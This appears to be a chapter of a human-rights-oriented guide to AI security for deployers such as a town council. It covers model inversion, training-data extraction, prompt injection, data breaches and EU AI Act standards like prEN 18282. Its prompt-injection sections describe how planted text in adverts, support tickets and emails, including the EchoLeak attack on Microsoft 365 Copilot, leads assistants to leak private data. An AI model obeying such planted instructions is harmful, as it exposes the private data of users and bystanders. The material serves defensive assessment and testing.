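Model inversion works backwards from a model's answers to approximate the data behind them. Suppose an activist group uses face recognition to unlock its office door, and the police obtain a copy of the model but not the photographs behind it. They could use an image generator trained on public photographs to produce a face, then check how strongly the model matches that face to a name on its list. They would adjust the face until the match was strong, hoping that it looked like the real person.

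Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for such attacks, but those rates are inflated. Researchers usually check a reconstructed face by showing it to a second recognition model trained on the same private photographs. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that the same meaningless patterns often fool both models. When they instead had a general-purpose AI model compare each reconstruction with real photographs of the person, the success rate of one attack fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 set-ups they re-examined reached 80%.

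The replacement judge also makes mistakes. It missed about 6% of genuine pairs and wrongly matched about 4% of photographs of different people, but errors of that size cannot explain a drop of 63 points. The results also depended heavily on which public photographs the attacker used. One attack succeeded in 80% of attempts when they came from the same celebrity collection as the private ones, and in 55% when they came from elsewhere.

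A 28% success rate is still serious for the activists if the police can check each face against an identity card database. A failed reconstruction can also do harm, because it may resemble someone who has never been to the office.

### Training-data extraction

An extraction attack recovers training text from a model. Models memorise some of their training data, and the attacker writes prompts that might lead the model to reproduce it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-J-6B, an older open model, received 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header. The replies in each run contained, on average, 374 different email addresses that appear in the model's training data, which included the published emails of the energy company Enron. The model also invented plausible addresses, and an attacker without the training data would struggle to distinguish these from the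 real ones.

A former partner would have a narrower aim, which is to find one person. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested that case by fine-tuning a model on medical and legal conversations into which they had inserted invented personal details. The attacker knew only a name and made 50 guesses at each detail:

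| Detail | Right answer among the 50 guesses | Same model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address, medical data | 16% | 8% |
| City, medical data | 16% | 11% |
| City, legal data | 36% | About 30% |
| Date of birth, either data set | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The right-hand column shows how much of the apparent leak is guesswork. An email address can often be guessed from a name, and many people live in a few large cities. The rest, 5 to 8 percentage points for cities and email addresses, comes from the model's memory. Even a list of 50 cities could be useful to a former partner who knows where a woman's relatives live and can use that to shorten it considerably.

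The attack also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that the team could fine-tune and query only through Google's service. It raised the share of email addresses recovered from 5% to 13%. Among three sizes of one open model, the largest leaked the most.

Removing personal details before training protects people only partly and can make the model less useful. When Furukawa and Oprea used a popular tool for this, it missed nearly half of the mentions of locations, which are the details a resident in hiding needs removed. In medical tasks that required personal details, 36% of the model's answers contained leftover placeholders.

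Organisations that train a model together can leak data through the updates they share during training. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovered names, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment, exactly as written, from a single update based on 128 sentences from the Enron emails. The model was small, with 160 million parameters, but hospitals that try to protect patients by sharing updates instead of records should not assume that the updates are anonymous.

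### How much large models leak in practice

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have overstated the danger of models memorising text from their original training. Developers train on huge collections and usually show the model each text only a few times, so the model is unlikely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appears fewer than four times. Hayes and colleagues' limited success with membership inference fits this view.

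Commercial products can still reproduce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in 2025 and recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% or less. Those models are no longer current, and a bestseller widely quoted online is far easier to memorise than a chat one resident typed once. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a product's safeguards can fail than that the product will reveal a stranger's address.

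The risk from fine-tuning is much less disputed. Mireshghallah and Li consider it real, and the experiments on fine-tuned models support them. An assessor should therefore find out whether anyone fine-tunes the model on users' chats. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in autumn 2025 all the major providers used consumers' conversations for training unless the user opted out, and a user who had opted out could still hand over a whole conversation by rating an answer with a thumbs up or down. Business customers generally had better terms, so a council employee who pastes a case file into a personal account may expose a resident whom the council's contract would have protected.

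A good result on one privacy test does not show that a model would do well on another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts that membership inference identified and those that a model would reproduce. A supplier that has tested only for extraction therefore cannot rule out that someone could confirm a patient's presence in the training data.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

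A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it looks up as one stream of text. It cannot always tell which parts are commands and which are only material to read, and prompt injection exploits this weakness.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A former partner might type instructions into the housing chatbot that override its rule against discussing other residents. This can work only if the chatbot can access other residents' chats, so the surest protection is to remove that access.

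In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page that someone else's assistant then reads. The assistant may use the permissions its user gave it against her, even if she does nothing wrong and sees nothing unusual. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, describes web-browsing agents as highly susceptible to this attack.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta". An assistant has it when it can do all of the following:

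- read private data
- read content that an attacker could have written
- send information out.

Suppose the town upgrades its chatbot to help residents apply for flats. The new version reads a resident's email to find her documents, reads advertisements on the web, and writes to landlords. A former partner who guesses which town she is in could post a false advertisement with hidden instructions for the assistant to send him her details. Without access to her email, the assistant would have little to give him. If it read only advertisements that the council had checked, his instructions would not reach it, and if it could not send messages, it could not send him the details directly.

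The channel through which an agent leaks private data can be hard to recognise. Mireshghallah and Li cite a case, reported by the security company General Analysis, in which text in a customer support ticket could make a coding agent read private records from a database and write them into the same ticket, where the attacker could read them by reopening it. An assessor therefore needs to list every place an agent can write to, including its email account, shared documents and web addresses it can open.

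Many products ask the user to approve an agent's actions. Mireshghallah and Li report that people are largely ineffective at spotting privacy harms this way, and someone applying for emergency housing is unlikely to do better. Information-flow control is more dependable. It labels data by sensitivity and uses those labels to block data from reaching certain destinations.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found that this was the only kind of safeguard to cover two poorly protected risks. Harmless facts, such as the name of a child's school and the time of a bus, can become revealing when combined, and an attacker can piece facts together over several sessions. The survey also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy, so a supplier's good score probably covers only part of the data its agent can reach.

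### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw of this kind in a major product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send internal data out of the company without the recipient clicking on anything. The email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, along with other material, to answer an ordinary work question. Microsoft had several protections, including a filter for injected instructions, and the attack bypassed each in turn.

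Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), and it became public that June. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

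The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. News reports described the data at risk as contracts, legal documents, internal messages and financial information, but a company's mailboxes also contain personal information, such as sick notes, harassment complaints and letters from customers. Most of the people in those emails had never used Copilot and could not have switched it off.

The delay of about four months between report and repair also matters for a rights review, because customers who did not know about the flaw could not decide to disconnect their most sensitive mailboxes in the meantime. A public announcement before the repair would have helped attackers as well as customers, so a contract might instead require the supplier to warn customers privately or to switch off the affected function for high-risk users.

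### Ordinary breaches

Most known leaks from AI services have not required any knowledge of AI. The open DeepSeek database and the misconfigured storage behind Chat & Ask AI are typical. Others happened because of a confusing button, a dishonest add-on or a supplier:

| Incident | What went wrong | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGPT, February 2025 | Breach of a company that resells access to several models | Over 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts |
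| Grok, 2025 | A share button made conversations searchable by the public | Over 370,000 conversations |
| Urban Cyber Security's browser extensions, 2025 | Tools sold as privacy protection collected users' chats | 8 million people |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection | No known victims |

The figures for OmniGPT and Grok come from Mireshghallah and Li. Access Now describes the browser extensions, which recorded what people typed into chatbots and the replies. Koi, the security company that discovered this, says the extensions' maker passed the data to data brokers. Access Now also reports that an attacker accessed OpenAI users' names, email addresses and locations through an outside analytics company. OpenAI's customers had probably never heard of that company, and an assessment limited to the model would not have included it.

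Weak account protection is another common problem. Access Now notes that many popular AI apps offer little beyond a password, and Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins appeared on criminal marketplaces. Whoever buys a login can read the account's saved conversations without hacking anything.

Ordinary security failures have exposed far more people than attacks on AI models, although nobody has published a comparable count of victims for membership inference, inversion, extraction or prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) cites one survey in which about 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, and another in which 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. Neither figure separates stolen passwords from attacks on models.

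This comparison is imperfect because exposure is not the same as harm, and some of these leaks may have been found before anyone misused the data. Ordinary leaks are also easier to detect than attacks. A researcher can find an open database by scanning the internet, but an extraction attack looks like a user asking questions, and an injected instruction may leave no trace that the victim would notice. Ordinary failures clearly deserve attention first, but the lack of known victims of these attacks proves little, as with poisoning.

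Researchers have prioritised these risks differently. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leaks of training data and only 2.0% were about leaks through agents. A town that plans its tests from the academic literature could spend most of its budget on testing for memorised training data and fail to check who has the administrator's password.

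The two kinds of failure are also starting to merge. Access Now gives the example of OpenClaw, free software that thousands of people used to set up personal AI agents with very poor security settings. A bad setting on a chat app exposes the chats, but on an agent it can expose every account the agent can open.

### The argument for encryption

Access Now treats all this as a human rights issue because of what people tell chatbots when they use them for therapy, medical advice and companionship. These chats usually lack end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants in a conversation read it. If a company can read the chats, thieves can steal them from it and courts can order it to hand them over. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, sought access to more than 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. Mireshghallah and Li report that in May 2025 a federal court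 ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats, including those that users had deleted.

Assistants can also weaken the protection people get from encryption. WhatsApp encrypts messages between its users, but if one person in a chat asks Meta's built-in assistant to summarise it, the messages pass through Meta's servers, whether or not the other person agrees. An agent that runs at the operating system level goes further, since it can read messages on the device after the app has decrypted them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, calls this the "root permission problem".

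WhatsApp has responded by pointing to an advanced privacy setting that blocks such summaries, but users must switch it on separately for each chat. OpenAI lets users control whether search engines can show their shared chats, and says it is working on encryption that would begin on the user's device. It also plans automated systems to detect safety problems, which Access Now fears will amount to the on-device scanning it opposes. Several companies offer temporary chats, but when Mireshghallah and Li reviewed the policies, ChatGPT's could remain on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

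The safety argument has some force, because a provider that cannot read conversations will find it harder to notice that someone is planning to hurt a partner. But storing readable chats endangers people every day, including the partner, and the provider may never use them to help anyone.

Encryption also faces a technical obstacle, because a language model has to process a prompt in readable form. The encryption must therefore end either on the user's device or in a part of the server that the company cannot inspect. Small projects have shown that private assistants are possible. Access Now names MapleAI and Confer, which comes from a co-author of Signal's encryption protocol. A council could at least ask bidders whether they can offer something similar and, if not, how soon they can delete chats.

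Encryption would protect residents from an intruder on the server, a curious employee and many legal demands. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot had to process the emails' text to work. It also cannot help someone whose former partner is logged in to her account. Those cases need narrower permissions and better account protection.

### Journalists, activists and survivors of violence

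The same leak can embarrass one person and endanger another:

| Person affected | Possible attacker | What the attacker could learn | Rights at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Employer or insurer | That the patient's record is in a data set about HIV | Privacy, work, non-discrimination |
| Journalist | Government, or a company under investigation | A source's name, from a mailbox that an assistant can read | Expression, and the source's liberty and safety |
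| Activist | Government | Plans and contacts, by theft or legal order | Expression, assembly, liberty |
| Survivor of violence | Former partner | Her town, address or routine | Life, physical safety, privacy |

Shift Project, a centre that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, describes similar ways that data can lead to harm in *Business Model Red Flags*, its guide for company leaders. Someone who obtains leaked data can use it to threaten people or damage their reputations, which can harm their health or make them lose their jobs. Governments can use communications records to find, detain and torture activists, and data about LGBTQI people's online activity to persecute them.

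In October 2025, civil society groups from Myanmar sued the Norwegian telecom company Telenor. They allege that it gave customers' data to the military after the 2021 coup, and that the military used the data to track and arrest activists, some of whom it tortured. A chatbot provider may hold more revealing data than a phone company, because people tell chatbots what they think and intend to do.

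Under Shift's analysis, a company whose poor security lets outsiders reach personal data may itself have caused a privacy harm. If a thief then uses the data to threaten someone, the company may also have contributed to that harm, even though it did not intend it. The provider therefore cannot leave the threats entirely to the police.

A reporter may accept the risk of connecting an assistant to her mailbox, but the people in danger are often her sources, who have not accepted it. Sources who suspect that software reads their messages may stop writing, and the public can then lose the story even if no attack takes place. A newsroom can keep its assistant away from the accounts that receive tips.

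A survivor's former partner may already know the answers to her security questions, and AI can help him find any he doesn't. Mireshghallah and Li show an AI research assistant finding the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. A council's housing chatbot should therefore not let residents recover an account by answering personal questions. Sending a code to a phone is usually safer, unless the former partner still has the phone. The council should let each resident choose where the code goes and should log out every other device.

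## Choosing a security standard and reading its limits

A town council cannot test its benefit-flagging system against every attack, so it will probably ask the supplier which security standard it follows. The council may learn less from the answer than it hopes. Some documents only name threats, others list protective measures, and one lets an outside auditor certify how a company manages its AI. Another European standard already gives providers a legal advantage under the AI Act, and the draft standard prEN 18282 could eventually do the same. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which covers resistance to attack.

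### The clauses of prEN 18282

A provider that follows the draft starts by describing its system and ends with a file of evidence. The draft opens with a general clause on the framework, and the next seven clauses cover the work. The examples for the benefit-flagging system are hypothetical.

| Clause | The provider's task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances and assets | Past cases, the trained model and claimants' files |
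| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI | New cases enter the training data without a check |
| 8 | Identify threats | Someone with a stolen login mislabels one neighbourhood's claims |
| 9 | Determine which risks are relevant | The system flags honest families |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | A second person approves each label |
| 11 | Test | Testers mislabel cases in a copy of the data and compare the results |
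| 12 | Document | The provider records all of this and updates the instructions for use |

The standard distinguishes circumstances, which are short-term conditions that shape a risk (such as the week in which the town pays benefits), from the environment, which is the long-term setting (such as the council's computer network). It also defines "exposure-restricted data" as data that pose an unacceptable risk if unauthorised parties see them, but does not specify who bears that risk. A provider could apply the label to its trade secrets and overlook claimants' addresses, so whoever completes clause 6 needs the council's map of affected people.

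Clause 10, the longest, has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack in Article 15. Against poisoned cases, the provider might restrict who can add records (prevent) and compare the share of flagged claims between neighbourhoods (detect). If it found an attack, it could suspend the flags (respond) and retrain the model on clean records (resolve). It could also ensure that a flag alone never stops a payment (control). The drafters explain that controls support the system's continued operation. Human rights due diligence adds a duty to give families the payments they have already missed.

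Language models get surprisingly little space in the draft. The subclause on threats to generative AI starts on page 35, and the next clause starts on page 36. The subclause also lacks the five headings that the other attacks have. The drafters define direct and indirect prompt injection, but no heading in the testing clause names either. Testers could cover both under adversarial testing or red-teaming, but a council buying a chatbot should ask for the results on each by name.

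The acceptance criteria and the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge in clause 11 will help a buyer interpret test results. Most of the documentation under clause 12 goes into the technical file, but one subclause covers the instructions for use, which deployers receive.

### From draft to harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on the draft, in which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026. Lithuanian readers could comment from 15 May to 14 July, and German readers until 15 July. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. Until then, a warning on the cover tells readers not to call the document a European Standard. No supplier can yet hold a certificate for the finished version, although an online catalogue selling the draft already invites readers to contact "accredited certification bodies for this standard".

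The first edition may contain known weaknesses. The AI standards were running late, and in October 2025 *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional way to speed them up. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A flaw that a national body pointed out in June 2026 could therefore still be in the standard that providers use in 2027.

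Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means an authority has to prove that the system does not meet the legal requirement. A regulator can still rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that a system leaks claimants' files, so the Commission slightly overstated its effect when it described manufacturers that comply as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

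The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each harmonised standard, called Annex ZA in these drafts, matches clauses to articles of the Act, and a buyer should read it first. prEN 18282 covers the requirement to resist attacks, so conforming to it would not show that the provider had managed risks to people's rights under Article 9.

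### What prEN 18282 leaves out

The drafters acknowledge that their standard does not cover conventional security, such as protecting the servers and networks on which an AI system runs. A provider could therefore in principle meet every clause and still leave a chat database open to the internet, as DeepSeek did. Most known leaks from AI services came from failures of this kind. The drafters expect providers to use other standards for conventional security, and a buyer needs evidence that the provider meets those as well as this one.

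They also state that the standard does not replace requirements for fundamental rights, data governance or human oversight. This is reasonable, provided that somebody addresses those requirements. It becomes dangerous when a council treats a security standard as the rights assessment because the supplier has sent nothing else.

Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use an alternative measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is reasonable because defences against some attacks are still immature. But two suppliers could then both claim conformity, one with a strong defence and the other with a weaker substitute, and the council would not see the justification. The council should ask each bidder to list its substitutions and the reasons for them.

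The draft also retains the AI Act's focus on unauthorised third parties, so an analysis based on the draft could again miss a manager with a valid administrator account. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that its measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks.

### How a security finding reaches the people it concerns

prEN 18282 does not set up a separate risk management system. The provider takes its results into the general process for managing an AI system's risks, which is the subject of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228. The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation. The enquiry draft, like that of prEN 18282, is dated May 2026.

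The two drafts start from different ideas of risk. A note in prEN 18282 links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to data or property when that damage can affect people. CEN-CENELEC state that prEN 18228 is not for managing risks that organisations face. A leaked file can therefore count as a small loss under prEN 18282 but a grave risk under prEN 18228.

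prEN 18228 links a hazard to harm through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation. If the council used its housing chatbot to decide who qualifies for emergency housing, the provider might complete the chain like this:

| Link | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot can retrieve other applicants' files |
| Risk scenario | A former partner questions it until it reveals one |
| Hazardous situation | He knows which shelter a resident is in |
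| Harm | He attacks her |

The security team can supply the first two entries from its work under prEN 18282. For the other two, it needs the threat model the council wrote with the shelter's staff.

The drafters' definition of foreseeable misuse should help, because it covers intentional misuse and the behaviour of all types of relevant users. The former partner therefore belongs in the analysis even if an engineer would not call him a hacker. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the provider collects and reviews information about the system's use.

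The weak point is that providers judge what risk is acceptable. They must set objective criteria, but the draft contains no acceptable risk levels. A single level would hardly suit both a system that sifts job applications and one that helps to steer a surgical robot. As a result, a software company may decide how much danger to a woman in hiding is tolerable, and neither she nor the council may ever learn how much it accepted.

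Annex C gives guidance on setting these criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, not part of the requirements. One section covers how protection varies between rights. Human rights law allows governments to limit privacy for good reasons, for example, but never allows torture. A formula that multiplies probability by severity cannot capture that difference. A council that has carried out a HUDERIA analysis can ask for the provider's criteria and compare them with its own estimate of severity.

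### The first presumption covers procedures

EN 18286, the first finished standard for the AI Act, addresses how providers organise their work by setting requirements for their quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from Estonia's standards body EVS, describes the standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation.

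The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the Commission has since published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the first for any AI Act standard. Providers that implement EN 18286 are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise that it follows a harmonised AI Act standard without having shown that any of its systems resists an attack.

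EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about four months after publication. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity from about May 2027, well before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December. If publication were delayed by six months, providers would have only a few weeks to spare.

Few outsiders can follow this process. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. Price is also an obstacle, as the German edition of the CEN and CENELEC draft on cybersecurity costs at least €149.80. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, a ruling that residents and charities can cite when they ask to read one.

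CEN-CENELEC's planned technical report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain how the standards fit together, but following it will not give a presumption of conformity. In the meantime, a table in the ETUC newsletter matches the standards to the Act's requirements.

### Documents for naming threats

A threat catalogue gives testers and suppliers a common vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one, AI 100-2, whose 2025 edition separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI. It classifies them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This precision is useful because experts sometimes use the same term differently, as with the two meanings of "model inversion".

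ATLAS, a free online database from the American non-profit MITRE, describes attacks step by step. It lists attackers' tactics and techniques along with case studies, and MITRE updates it frequently. One category covers external harms, including financial damage, reputational damage, and harm to users and society.

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, publishes shorter lists for developers. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection. It also includes the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", where a system has more permissions or freedom to act than it needs. OWASP added a separate list for AI agents in December 2025.

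Under the NIST taxonomy, a tester would classify the former partner's fake advertisement for a flat as indirect prompt injection. Using the OWASP list, the tester would also examine the assistant's permissions, and ATLAS would help them trace the steps from the advertisement to the outgoing message. But the tester would still need the council's threat model to identify the former partner as a possible attacker.

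### Documents for choosing protective measures

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to the disposal of its data and models. ETSI, a recognised European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification in April 2025 and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. It is not intended for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

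Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a supplier could ignore much of the advice in a standard and still conform to it. A buyer can ask for a list of the recommendations the supplier skipped.

The British code acknowledges people outside the organisation better than most security documents do. It recognises "affected entities" as well as developers, operators, data custodians and users, and one principle concerns communication with users and affected entities. But it offers no method for assessing how badly an attack would harm those entities.

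An "EN" number is not enough to give a standard a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In EU law, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, calls the ETSI standard "a harmonized framework", which readers could take to mean that it gives this presumption.

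NIST is working on two newer tools. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Its control overlays, proposed in August 2025, adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as an AI assistant, a fine-tuned predictive model or a group of agents. NIST issued both for comment, so a contract that refers to either should name the version and date.

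ISO/IEC 27090 will offer international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC cited it and adapted its definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282. Engineers who know one of these documents should therefore recognise much of the vocabulary in the other. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it suits an engineer choosing defences better than a buyer who wants a certificate.

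The *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is more practical. It contains measures, a section on technical documentation and a self-assessment questionnaire. Its annex on access policies has separate parts for providers and deployers, which is useful for a council that controls its own staff accounts but not the supplier's model.

### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. An independent body can certify an organisation's management system, but this does not certify its individual products.

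ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on doing this. It therefore covers more of the effects outside the company than most security standards do. An auditor can check that the company has a process for these assessments and uses it, but may not examine the assessment of the particular system that a council wants to buy.

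An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. A company with the certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures but still has to check them against the Act.

A buyer can learn more from the scope of a supplier's certificate than from the logo on the supplier's website. The buyer should check which offices and activities the certificate covers, who issued it and when it expires. The supplier must also keep a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and explains any it has excluded. If the certificate doesn't cover the team that builds a council's chatbot, it is almost worthless to the council.

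### Comparing the evidence

| Document | Main use | Evidence it can produce | Does it ask who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Legal conformity, once in the Official Journal | Threats, measures and test results for one system | Barely; it leaves harm to rights to the wider risk process |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Legal conformity, once in the Official Journal | Risk analysis and acceptability criteria for one system | Yes, but the provider decides what is acceptable |
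| EN 18286 (2026) | Legal conformity with Article 17 | Records of a provider's quality management | Only indirectly |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Choosing measures | A record of which provisions the organisation meets | Partly; the code recognises affected entities |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Naming threats | A consistent description of an attack | By type of attack, without identifying the people |
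| NIST profile and overlays (issued as drafts) | Choosing measures | A list of priorities or controls | Mainly from the organisation's side |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft in May 2026) | Choosing measures | A record of threats and the defences chosen | Not its main purpose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Certifying a management system | A certificate and a statement of applicability | Yes, through a required impact assessment |
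| OWASP lists | Naming threats | A checklist of common weaknesses | Occasionally, in examples |
| MITRE ATLAS | Naming threats | The steps of an attack, with similar cases | It has a category for harm to users and society |

### Whether certificates replace judgement

Critics of certification fear that people stop thinking once they have a document to file, and that risk is real here. An official under pressure to launch a system can cite a certificate more easily than a shelter worker's doubts, and the presumption of conformity gives the provider's lawyers a similar advantage. An audit can also confirm that a provider followed its own criteria without anyone asking whether those criteria were decent. FRA's interviews suggest that many organisations would be content with this.

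Without a common standard, the council could not compare bidders' claims. One bidder might report that 2% of attacks succeeded and another 9%, but the first may have tried a few simple questions while the second hired experts with full knowledge of the model. If a standard required both to state their assumptions about the attacker and their acceptance criteria, the council could see that the second bidder's figure might be more reassuring. A small town with no security staff needs such a standard more than a large bank does.

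The reply is convincing about test evidence but much less so about the decision to accept a risk. Even for tests, prEN 18282 will not make bids fully comparable, because providers can substitute measures and decide which ones suit their circumstances. The council can use a standard to get evidence in a common form, then have someone who knows the residents decide what that evidence means for them. That person needs the authority to reject a system even if it has every certificate.

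### Three organisations, three choices

An EU provider of a high-risk system should build its procedures around EN 18286 now, because it already gives a presumption of conformity. For the system itself, the provider can work from prEN 18282 and prEN 18228, list the clauses it relies on, and check them against the final texts. It also needs a conventional security standard for its servers and accounts, and it should check its threats against ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, especially if it sells a chatbot. It should not pay for a certificate against a draft. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the provider can still comply with the Act if the final versions are late, but it will have to show directly how it meets each requirement.

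A deployer buying a system does not have to choose one standard for everything. It can accept evidence under any suitable one, as long as the supplier answers some further questions in writing:

- Which version did the supplier follow, and which systems and teams does any certificate cover?
- Which attacks did it test, and what did it assume the attacker knew?
- Which recommended measures did it replace or leave out?
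- What level of remaining risk did it accept, and whom could that risk harm?

If the supplier cannot answer the last question, the deployer should return to its own threat model before signing. It can use the ETSI standard or the Spanish guideline to check the parts it controls, such as staff accounts. prEN 18282 can also apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so a council can mention it in a tender for a simple information chatbot.

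A small non-profit, such as a charity that runs a chatbot for survivors of violence, should probably not buy a certificate. The money would protect more people if it paid for a few days of a tester's time. The charity can start with the free OWASP list, looking first at prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive permissions. It can then use the UK code to check passwords, suppliers, updates and the deletion of old chats. Neither document identifies whom a leak could endanger, so the charity should write down its answer to HUDERIA's question about attackers before it starts. If it cannot protect the chats, it can stop storing them.

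## Testing the system and interpreting the results

A supplier can follow a good standard and still run a test that gives the town very little information. Security testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on who attacked, how often they tried and which parts of the system they could reach.

### The order of a test campaign

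1. Choose the attacks from the threat model.
2. Decide what the attacker knows and can reach.
3. Set up the whole system as people will use it.
4. Write down which results would be acceptable.
5. Run the attacks.
6. Record the conditions and the results.
7. Test again when something changes.

The upgraded housing chatbot reads a resident's email and writes to landlords. Based on the threat model, testers can start with two attacks, in which the resident's former partner either questions the chatbot about her or plants an advertisement containing hidden instructions. The testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. If they count only replies that reveal her full address, they will miss one that names her child's school, which may be enough for him to find her.

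Testers usually describe an attacker's technical knowledge in three levels:

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Only how the system responds | Anyone typing into the public page |
| Grey box | Part of the design, such as the hidden instructions | A former employee of the software firm |
| White box | The model's parameters, the code and the defences | An insider, or anyone if the system is free to download |

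The plan should also state what the attacker knows about the victim, what kind of account the attacker has, and how many attempts the attacker could make before anyone noticed. It often makes sense to give testers more technical knowledge than the likely attacker has, because they may have only a week to do what the attacker may have a year to do.

The town should set its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. If it first learns that 2% of attacks succeeded and then decides whether 2% is tolerable, the launch date will influence the answer.

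Records matter because tests can contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, corrects earlier reports that labelled some results "without thinking" when a changed default setting had caused the models to reason before answering. Testers should record the version, settings, safeguards, attacks, number of attempts and definition of success, so that someone else can repeat the test.

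A new model version, data source, permission or user group is a reason to test again, as is a newly published attack. The draft CEN and CENELEC standard has a subclause on such life-cycle triggers.

### The model and the product around it

The housing chatbot consists of a language model, a search function, filters, user accounts and a connection to residents' email. An attack may succeed through any of these parts, and a filter may stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone.

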